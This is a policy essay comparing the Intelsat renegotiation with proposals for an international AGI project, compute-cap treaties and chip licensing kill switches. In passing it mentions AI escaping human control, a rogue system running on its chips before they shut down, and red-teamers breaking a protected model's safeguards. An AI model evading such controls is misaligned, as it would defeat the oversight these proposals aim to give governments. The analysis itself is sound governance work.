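American presidents have kept the emergency of September 2001 in force partly because they both hold its powers and decide whether to renew it. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, is a rarer case in which the strongest party gave up control. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the Americans most of the votes and let an American company run the satellites. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management away from the company. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), suggest that an international project to build AGI could follow this example. The main objection is that AGI might make its holder too strong for anyone to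 enforce a promise to give up control.

### A satellite system under American control

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory, and a global network would also carry American culture to developing countries. The phone company AT&T planned its own network, but the government expected it to serve only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with other nations.

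The United States could have built the system alone. Comsat raised $200 million from investors. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system but concluded that their technology was not good enough, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get. The interim agreement opened for signature in August 1964.

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the full text. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, which depended on how much they expected to use the system. An annex gives the United States 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and fifteen others 18.4 together. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, which is probably a slip. Later members could take up to 17 percent in total, and everyone else's share would shrink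 in proportion. If they had taken all 17 percent, an American share of 61.0 percent would have fallen to 50.6, close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 that Forethought reports, while a share of 60.1 percent would have fallen below half.

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, it also needed partners with 12.5 percent of the votes. If members still disagreed after 60 days, 8.5 percent was enough for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the United States could eventually outvote a united Europe, but not all its partners at once. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

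### The renegotiation

Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink. European governments accepted American control at first because they could bargain again later from a stronger position, and the interim agreement set a timetable for this:

1. By January 1, 1969, at the latest, Intelsat's governing committee had to send every member government a report on permanent arrangements, representing "all shades of opinion".
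2. Within three months of the report, the United States had to convene a conference.
3. Members would try to bring a new agreement into force by January 1, 1970.

This was a review trigger rather than a sunset clause, because the interim agreement stayed in effect until a new one replaced it. If the talks had failed, the Americans would have remained in control. A dissatisfied member could leave on three months' notice but still had to pay toward contracts Intelsat had already signed.

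The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in February 1969, both on time, but reaching agreement took much longer. The American government had proposed only modest changes in October 1967. Its paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues* says these would have kept Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and given an assembly of all members a minor role. But Intelsat had about 69 members by the time of the talks. An American negotiator told the COMSAT History Project that the members wanted an international organization "rather than a U.S. dominated one", which he thought was one reason the talks took so long.

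Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and delegates agreed on a text in May 1971. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) came into force on February 12, 1973.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61.0 percent at first, never below 50.5 | At most 40 percent, regardless of use |
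| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Assembly of member states | None | One vote per country |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

The new agreement came three years late. The delay suited the United States, which had wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible. The United States had already used its majority to choose geostationary satellites, the decision it cared about most. These satellites stay above a fixed point on the Earth and work with cheaper ground stations, so developing countries could afford to use them.

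Delegates also disagreed about what the new text meant for a proposed separate system that received less than two thirds of the assembly's vote. According to a document published by the US State Department, on one reading the assembly needed a two-thirds vote to reject a system as well as to approve it. The American delegation thought that any proposal that fell short of two thirds had automatically failed. The difference mattered because the United States had given European governments assurances about how it would act after a rejection.

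The renegotiation ended American control of Intelsat, but the organization still dominated the market. Competitors ended that dominance over the next three decades. National satellite systems came first, then regional ones, and in the 1990s fiber-optic cables took over most of the phone traffic between fixed points. Member governments privatized Intelsat in 2001.

### Why the United States kept its promise

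The timetable made it hard for the Americans to avoid the talks. To do so, they would have had to break a specific duty to convene a conference, when every member government already had a report on the alternatives. But it could not force them to concede anything, since the interim terms would continue if the talks failed.

The United States had stronger reasons to compromise. Satellites could connect calls only to countries with ground stations, which other governments had to build or permit. The United States also needed other countries' votes in the international body that allocated radio frequencies. Above all, it wanted to win over developing countries, and clinging to control of a supposedly shared system would have undermined that aim.

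The partners' ability to leave probably mattered less. France and Germany did not launch a regional communications satellite until 1974, and did so on an American rocket. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. The partners had leverage in 1971 mostly because the United States wanted their cooperation.

The stakes were also modest. The American military had separate satellites for classified messages, so losing control of Intelsat did not endanger the country, and the United States could still hold the largest share of the vote. Forethought cites estimates of around $23 billion for today's satellite communications market and more than $600 billion for the AI market.

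We cannot tell from a single case which of these reasons was decisive. MacAskill and Hadshar also chose Intelsat because it worked, so the case is evidence that a dominant country can keep such a promise, but not that dominant countries usually do.

### An interim treaty for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar favor an interim arrangement partly because an intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI that can do AI research improves itself very quickly. The first project to build AGI might then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Whoever had written the project's rules would in effect have written the constitution of a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar argue from option value that people should not settle such a constitution in advance, because they would design a better one after more thought and with the help of AGI.

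The voting rules are another reason to make the arrangement temporary. Forethought wants each country's voting power to be fixed, because after AGI a country might multiply its population, for example with digital citizens, and take over any system that allocated votes by population. But populations may change so much that fixed shares become badly unfair and need to be revised.

In January 2026 MacAskill published a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and other countries could join later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, which would give the project a near-monopoly on the most advanced AI. In Forethought's draft, this arrangement is interim, and definitive terms are due within five years of AGI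 or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

The draft does not require anyone to convene a conference or write a report, as the provisions that started the Intelsat talks did. It also does not say what happens if members miss the deadline. MacAskill meant it as a rough sketch and expected many specifics to be wrong, but the default matters more here than the date. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep its majority. If they lapsed, the partners would lose their legal rights over the project while the United States kept the data centers on its territory. A sunset clause normally protects people by ending a power, but this one could end the limits on US power instead.

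The start of the five-year period is also uncertain. The draft uses Forethought's demanding definition of AGI, so a system could give its owner enormous military power without starting the period. If members disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, an expert committee would decide. The draft doesn't specify who would appoint the committee, and appointments are not on its list of major decisions, so the United States could probably choose the committee by itself.

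### What the votes would protect

The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and win ordinary votes alone. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that respected the limits on training, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Only countries could vote, though companies could also buy shares.

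Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. They include which company builds the AGI, what limits to put on its goals, when to deploy it and whether to change the treaty. According to Forethought's summary of the plan, two thirds of the founding members must also agree. That means six of the nine, so any four partners could block a major decision.

The draft treaty omits this second condition, which could be serious. If unsold shares and shares owned by companies do not count toward the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes before any later investors joined. That is 67.5 percent, slightly more than the two thirds it would need to make major decisions alone. MacAskill presumably did not intend this, and negotiators could easily correct it, but the partners' protection depends heavily on the rule about founding members.

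Even with that rule, the partners could block decisions but could not adopt definitive terms without the consent of the United States, which would always have more than a third of the votes. Intelsat's voting rules also gave the United States a veto, but in that case it had other reasons to agree.

Readers of Forethought's proposal on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether such an arrangement would spread power. One called it a permanent dictatorship by a small group of countries and could not see why China, Europe or South America would accept it. Another replied that several nations sharing power would be better than private development, where one company might pull ahead of the rest or a handful of similar American executives might control everything. MacAskill concedes that the plan leaves out most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the best that the United States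 would accept, since the likely alternative is American control with no partners.

### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill's summary of the plan includes two physical safeguards to back up the votes, but the draft treaty does not. They are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centers once they contain AGI.

Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that could shut down all the data centers. A footnote in Forethought's proposal says, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this," and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the partners' chips were all on their own territory, destroying them would still leave the United States with half the project's computing power.

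Kill switches also conflict with good security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which discusses a project run by the US government alone, recommends disconnecting the data centers from outside networks. This protects them from hackers but rules out a remote off switch, so even the president would have to order a stop through a designated person inside the project. Foreign leaders would presumably need trusted staff inside every American data center, whom the United States could expel.

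The threat is also too drastic for many disputes. A partner might shut down the project if American soldiers surrounded a data center, but probably not because the United States asked for another year to negotiate. Legislatures kept most of the temporary powers they adopted after 2001 through repeated, routine extensions, none of which would have seemed to justify such an extreme response.

The other safeguard would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which in practice would split the key that unlocks the weights. The simplest version needs two people to recover a key. The key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one other point on the line. Two points determine the line and so reveal the key,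 but a single point is consistent with every possible key. To require six people, the method replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

Dividing the weights would protect a stored model well. A thief who stole five pieces would learn nothing, and the United States could not restart the model alone. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and AGI is useful only while it is running. Once six founders had agreed to switch it on, American staff in an American data center could try to copy the working version. The model might also help them build a successor with undivided weights. MacAskill includes divided weights only "if technically feasible", and the difficulty is keeping them divided while the model runs.

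### Who could refuse, before and after AGI

The partners would have considerable power before AGI exists. The Netherlands makes machines that chip factories cannot currently replace, and Japan, South Korea and Germany are also essential to the chip supply chain. Forethought thinks these countries could threaten to withhold chips and equipment from the United States or sell them to China. In this respect the United States needs its allies more than it did in 1964, when it had all the satellite technology itself.

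| Who could refuse | Before AGI | After AGI, if the project has a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the chip supply chain | Could withhold chips and machines | Little leverage once the project has enough chips |
| Other allied governments | Could withhold money, researchers and access to their markets, or start a rival project | Little leverage, since the project no longer needs their help |
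| Scientists and engineers | Could refuse to join, or leave | Little leverage, since AI can do their work |
| China and other outsiders | Could race, steal the weights or threaten war | Little leverage if the project can disarm them |
| The United States | Could build AGI alone | Could keep the data centers and reject new terms |

Intelsat's partners could expect their position to improve as the American lead shrank. With AGI the lead might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. The draft treaty would still allow the decisive talks to take place up to five years after AGI, a very long time in an intelligence explosion, and by then the partners could be at their weakest.

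Some features of the plan would make this worse. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments, but that lead would also make the project harder for outsiders to resist. Forethought recognizes that including the chip-making countries also removes a check, because they could otherwise have used their position to demand the weights. Taiwan, where the leading chip manufacturer is based, would have neither a founder's vote nor a kill switch, because MacAskill hopes that leaving it out of the founding group would make China more willing to join.

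Forethought offers a simple calculation in favor of sharing control. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the leader of a democracy would try to become a dictator. If four leaders had to cooperate to take over the project, the chance would be 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16 percent. This assumes that one leader could not succeed alone and that the leaders' ambitions are independent, although authoritarian movements often spread between countries. If the United States could disable the kill switches and copy the weights, the chance would return to 20 percent, however many countries had signed the treaty.

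MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim to have solved this. Forethought's open questions include whether members could enforce their commitments once one of them had a decisive advantage. Forethought accepts that a project with such an advantage might return power to others, but says "that would be the project's choice".

### Doubts about the plan

MacAskill became less confident in the plan after writing it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly limited, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI safe. Forethought published the notes, describing them as work in progress that it did not expect to continue.

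If he is right about a limited explosion, the objection about enforcement is also weaker. Competitors would stay close behind, the project would still need chips and customers, and the talks might go much as Intelsat's did. But a limited explosion would also weaken the case for a single project, so the treaty would be easiest to renegotiate if there had been little need to centralize in the first place. It would be most useful in an intermediate case, where the project had a large lead that its partners could still threaten.

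It may also be too late to follow Intelsat's example. The United States faced no serious competition in communications satellites, and the Soviet system remained small. A reader of the proposal compared the present race between the United States and China to the nuclear arms race at the time of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In this reader's view, governments rejected the plan because the race it was meant to prevent had already begun.

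Holding the talks earlier would address part of the enforcement problem. Forethought has also outlined a convention under which the United States would stop frontier development for a month when AI reached defined thresholds and invite other countries to draft treaties. The partners would still have some leverage then. But a month is very short, given that Intelsat's members needed four years from their first conference to bring new terms into force. Talks before AGI would also give up the main advantage of waiting, which is knowing more. A compromise would be to settle the default and the means of enforcement before AGI and leave the rest of the constitution for later. Agreements that limit training avoid some of this difficulty because they do not create a shared AGI that one member could seize.

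### Keeping the ability to change course

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* argues that the leaders of a government project should be prepared to abandon the attempt to build AGI quickly if they find strong evidence that they cannot do so safely. It calls this "maintaining optionality".

The recommended procedure makes it easier to stop the project than to continue it. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted at once by going to a designated official. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. A report would be due within an hour, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision. The project would also stop automatically at set checkpoints, such as before a model is trained, used internally or given access to new systems. It would continue only if the staff convinced a supermajority of the board that the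 next step was safe. Reversible decisions, such as adopting a new test, would need only a simple majority.

At these checkpoints the project pauses if the board does nothing, which is the opposite of Intelsat's default. The board's independence would be important because the president might want to go ahead. Under the proposal, Congress would give the board legal authority. The suggested model is an existing nuclear safety board with five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three can be from the same party.

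*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues for stopping the development of superhuman AI, doubts that people would use such a power often enough. It notes that NASA had postponed the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last launch three times, and predicts that an AI project whose safety test had failed three times would go ahead on the fourth attempt out of embarrassment. A couple of disasters illustrate a pressure to proceed that would remain even if the project had no rivals, though they are too few to show how many delays people will generally tolerate. A supermajority rule might help the board resist that pressure.

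*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* largely leaves aside the danger of the project itself becoming too powerful. It suggests that an emergency shutdown or military intervention might be used against a coup by insiders, and it limits the board to technical questions. But the same checkpoints could also limit the power of an international project. If each new stage of training needed the consent of six of the nine founders, the partners could demand progress on the definitive agreement before consenting, while the project still needed their chips.

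## Treaties and chip controls that limit AI training until conditions are met

Governments could also slow dangerous AI development together without running a joint project. Several researchers have proposed agreements under which members would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and raise the cap once larger models were safe enough. Drafters must decide what ends the restriction, who judges whether that condition has been met, and what happens if members disagree. Some proposals would build some of these rules into the chips, which would stop working unless an outside authority kept renewing their permission to run.

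### What a compute cap limits

Developers measure training compute in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Training a leading model takes so many that it requires thousands of specialized chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating compute instead of data or algorithms: large data centers are hard to hide, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted.

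*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks until developers can do so safely, which might take decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a thousandth of the 10^27 limit in Forethought's AGI treaty. Some developers had already exceeded 10^24 by 2025, when training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

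The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a thousand of them would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations, while 16 would take about five years.

AI can keep advancing under a compute cap because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A cap that nobody revises therefore protects less every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what took 243 times as many at the start. To counter this, their treaty would also ban research into better training methods, though they admit that banning research is normally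 a bad idea.

### Finke's criteria for ending the restriction

The size of a training run is only a rough measure of its danger. To set conditions for lifting a limit on training, governments have to agree on what would make larger models safe, but they may fear different things, such as losing control of AI, engineered pandemics or mass unemployment. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specified an achievement that would end the treaty. Their exit terms mostly covered members that wanted to leave early.

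Finke calls a condition that loosens the cap once members meet it a relaxation condition, and judges such conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy is whether members meet the condition only when the risk has really fallen. Companies that want the cap lifted will try to satisfy the wording without the substance, and others may try to keep the cap in place when it is no longer needed.
- Verifiability is whether all members can tell that they have met it.
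- Preservation of sovereignty is whether a member has a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. For this ranking, Finke assumes that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when that fear led them to accept international inspections.

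| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the cap has no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
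| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Everyone can verify whether a training cap's expiry date has passed, but that date is unrelated to the danger. Companies that expect the cap to expire can use the last months to prepare a much larger training run, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure.

A record free of incidents is not clearly better evidence for lifting the cap, because someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident on purpose. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Even a record nobody had manipulated would show only that the models people were allowed to build had done little harm, so a "medium" rating for accuracy seems generous.

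Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting their limits. Like any single AGI project, it could concentrate power, so members would be replacing one safeguard with another that has its own dangers. Finke adds that if the condition required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

Only progress in preparedness gets the top grade for accuracy. Preparedness includes research that makes AI safer and plans for coping with its effects, such as cyberattacks and job losses. Members could appoint a council of experts to judge this progress, but a council asked for the overall probability of catastrophe might be more or less cautious than the governments it advised. Members could instead ask the council narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove mathematically that a useful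 system will stay within limits, or can explain a model's outputs using an exhaustive list of the concepts it uses.

Testing is more practical, but a model can easily pass a test before its protection is adequate. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had let members raise the cap once a model passed the first test, they might have done so just before learning that the protection was inadequate.

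Finke considers none of these conditions sufficient. Members could avoid the problem by restricting dangerous capabilities directly, for example by banning AI that can copy itself without help. They would not need a separate condition for relaxing such a rule, but they would have to agree on how to measure the capability, which is harder than counting operations.

### A five-year term

Finke proposes adopting the cap first and writing the conditions for relaxing it later. Governments also acted in stages to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would impose the limits immediately because AI changes much faster.

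The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organization would draft conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If members accepted the conditions, the agreement would move into its next phase. If they could not agree on them, the agreement would end unless members agreed to extend it for two more years.

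This default makes a needed cap fragile, because a government that wants to resume the race can reject every draft without showing that the danger has passed. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO, currently 32, would sign. If each of the 33 independently had a 98 percent chance of accepting a given draft, all of them would accept it only about half the time. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a smaller group of members decide. That would help, but the United States and China would surely belong to the group, and either might think it could win a race. In the worked example's terms, both r and q would be high.

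The argument for accepting this is that governments may refuse to join an agreement they cannot leave. Finke rates a fixed term higher on sovereignty than a cap with no planned end, and a cap offers no protection if the leading powers never sign it. A compromise would extend the agreement automatically for two years unless members voted to end it. Members would still have a real chance to reconsider, but a deadlock would not end the agreement.

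Any member could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data center takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to respond by the time the data center was finished. If members could reliably monitor chips in other countries, they would see the threat earlier and could accept a longer notice period. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites.

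The short notice period also helps a member that wants to leave for its own advantage. That member would still have its data centers and could spend the four months preparing its next model. The other members would probably do the same as soon as they heard, so one withdrawal by a leading power could end the agreement.

### A treaty with no end date

By contrast, Scher and colleagues' treaty lasts indefinitely by default, and the coalition holds a review conference every three years. Every member may attend, but amendments need a consensus of the executive council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. A technical body can change definitions and methods unless the council vetoes the changes.

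| | Finke's proposal | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, with a possible two more | Unlimited |
| If members cannot agree | Ends | Continues |
| Planned review | New conditions within five years | A conference every three years |
| Notice of withdrawal | 4 months | 12 months |
| What a departing member gives up | Nothing specified | Large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |

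Under this default, the limits stay in place if negotiations fail. But either the United States or China could keep them in force after the danger had passed, and other members would have no vote. The main text suggests conditions for lifting the limits, such as a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, but leaves the details open.

Leaving the treaty would be very hard. During its year of notice, a country would have to move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment into the coalition's control or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centers. Smaller countries might comply, but the United States and China have nuclear weapons and are unlikely to give up their chips to satisfy a treaty they are leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge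 this difficulty and cite North Korea, which accepted years of sanctions to build nuclear weapons.

They also admit that governments could abuse the treaty's tools, including central control of AI infrastructure and monitoring of researchers. They answer that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom. This supports having a treaty, but it does not show that the treaty should have no end date. They prefer a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short.

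### The fate of two nuclear treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 as a temporary agreement and later became permanent. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other members promised never to acquire any. Article X required a conference after 25 years, where a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it.

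In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote. In return, countries without nuclear weapons obtained stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles, but they gave up the chance to withhold a later renewal if the nuclear powers did not disarm. A compute cap could create a similar inequality if it let some countries keep powerful models they had already trained. The others would then have good reason to insist on a fixed duration, or at least on a vote that could change the cap's terms.

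New START, which capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, entered into force in February 2011 for ten years. In 2021 the two governments extended it by five years, the longest extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that the expiry left the two countries without a joint limit on these weapons for the first time in decades.

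Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Lewis and Stein mention reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. Nearly eight months after the expiry, negotiations on a replacement had still not begun. The Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but this falls far short of a new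 limit.

An expiry date puts pressure only on people who want to keep what is expiring. In 2015 the approaching end of Section 215 pushed senators to act because they wanted to keep the surveillance power. New START's end date could not have the same effect on an American government that preferred having no limits to having limits that left out China. A government that believed it was winning the AI race might likewise prefer to let a compute cap expire.

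The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 resembles a compute cap more closely, since it limited the size of warships and their guns. Its first term ran to the end of 1936, about 14 years after its signing, although Finke's appendix also refers to a 24-year period. The treaty would have continued if no member had given two years' notice, but Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended it for all five members. Treaties with no end date can also fail when one power leaves, as happened when the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

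### Chips that need permission to run

Finke assumes that members cannot shut down each other's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Other researchers want a stronger guarantee of compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements, six of which include kill switches or expiring chip licenses.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such a license as a temporary password. Details vary, but the basic process is as follows:

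1. The manufacturer gives the chip a counter and a way to recognize the licensing authority's digital signature.
2. The authority signs a license for a certain amount of work, using a secret key that only it holds.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds the permitted work to its counter. It can do this without an internet connection.
4. The counter falls as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip shuts down or slows sharply until its operator obtains another license.

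Ansari describes one design in which an expired license would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. Another design would spread thousands of small locks across the chip, each controlling something essential, so that an owner would have to defeat many of them. Ten thousand locks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

A license of this kind is a sunset clause built into hardware. It takes effect faster than a legal one because the chip stops when its allowance runs out, even in the middle of a task, whereas an agency can keep using an expired surveillance law under a savings clause. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this mechanism a "controllable pause button" because governments could use it after companies had installed the chips.

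Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would first try to make AI safer by holding people liable for the harm it causes (*d/acc*, 2025). If that were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He suggests that a year of emergency effort might achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

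Under this plan, industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep running, and at least one of the three would have no military ties. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the signers could not keep one company's or army's chips running while stopping the rest. Consumer devices would be exempt, which is one reason Buterin aims to cut computing power by less than 100 percent. Until the bodies withheld a signature, developers could work almost as before.

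### When a signature is missing

Buterin's chips need all three signatures, so any one of the bodies could stop them within about a week. This makes it easy to start a pause in an emergency, but also by mistake. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in a given week because of a cyberattack, a legal dispute or an error, the chance of an accidental shutdown within a year would be about 14 percent. Requiring only two signatures would lower it to about 0.02 percent, but a body that alone noticed a real danger could no longer stop the chips.

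Longer licenses would also reduce accidents. A three-month license would give the bodies time to fix a problem, but a rogue AI system might then have up to three months before its chips stopped. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question for systems that need approval from several parties.

A deliberate shutdown would also be disruptive. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and mainly restrict the training of new ones. Buterin's switch would stop both training and use, including any hospital or bank service that depends on the affected chips. The signers might therefore hesitate even when the evidence was alarming. Signing could also become a habit, as it has for the American presidents who have renewed the September 2001 emergency 25 times. Buterin's three bodies would have to sign more than 25 times in six months.

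Any one of the three bodies could start the pause by not signing, but all three would have to sign before the chips could run again. A single body could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely, past Buterin's goal of one to two years. Engineers could instead build chips that restart after two years without signatures. That would give the pause a true sunset, but it would require a clock that owners could not tamper with, and the chips would restart even if the danger had grown.

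### Who controls the switch

*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) argues that the real authority in a licensing system lies with whoever holds the signing key. The keyholder decides whether the chips run, whatever the treaty's voting rules are. A government with sole control of the key could threaten to shut down another country's AI industry over a trade dispute. Ansari calls this power a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will find unacceptable.

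Researchers have suggested several ways to divide this control. Scher and colleagues mention letting the United States and China install kill switches in each other's data centers, or making new chips depend on licenses from several countries, which could stop approving chips for any country that left the treaty. They left both ideas out of their draft treaty, which relies on milder deterrents. The kill switches that MacAskill proposed for an AGI project's founders would similarly have given the weaker partners leverage over the strongest.

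These arrangements let one party target another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) distinguishes rules that apply to every device from licenses that an authority can refuse to a particular developer. An authority that applies the same rules to everyone cannot easily use them against one opponent, but it also cannot stop a single dangerous developer without stopping the others. Buterin accepts that limitation to keep the signers from favoring anyone. In his view, export controls are based on the idea that only one side deserves trust.

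Equal treatment depends on every country's chips having the lock. If a shutdown left 5 percent of the world's computing power running and one government secretly owned most of that, that government would dominate AI. This would give it a reason to cause a shutdown and prolong it. If the chips need three keys to run, a thief would have to steal all three to keep them running illegally, but would only have to destroy one to stop them.

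Enforcement therefore includes searching for hidden chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider its weakest part. Satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, and the treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 16. Epoch AI has located facilities containing only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers could find many more. But the search gets harder as training methods improve, because a violation then takes fewer chips and more buildings could hide them.

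### What nobody has built yet

Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. Governments can already inspect data centers, restrict chip exports and monitor electricity use. Secure counters and off-switches on the chips still need research, and nobody has built a working prototype. Requiring several parties to approve a training run is even further off, and Ansari classes it as speculative because it has no prototype and no settled way to manage the keys or choose the signatories.

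Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the metering, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The second stage is slow because older chips without locks keep working. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, older chips would still provide more than a tenth of the total for over three years, and Buterin's 90 percent cut would be impossible until then. An agreement that started today under Finke's plan would reach its first deadline before the locks were widespread.

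A treaty could begin with simpler methods. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use to work in known data centers, because a site's operator can cut off all its chips at once. Chip licenses would mainly reduce the need for inspectors. They might make a treaty more acceptable but would not solve the problem of unknown sites.

The hardware could also become obsolete. Buterin calls the pause button a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Ansari warns that chip production may spread to more countries while engineers are still developing the locks. Governments that want this option in a later emergency would therefore have to fund the research before they agree whether to use it.

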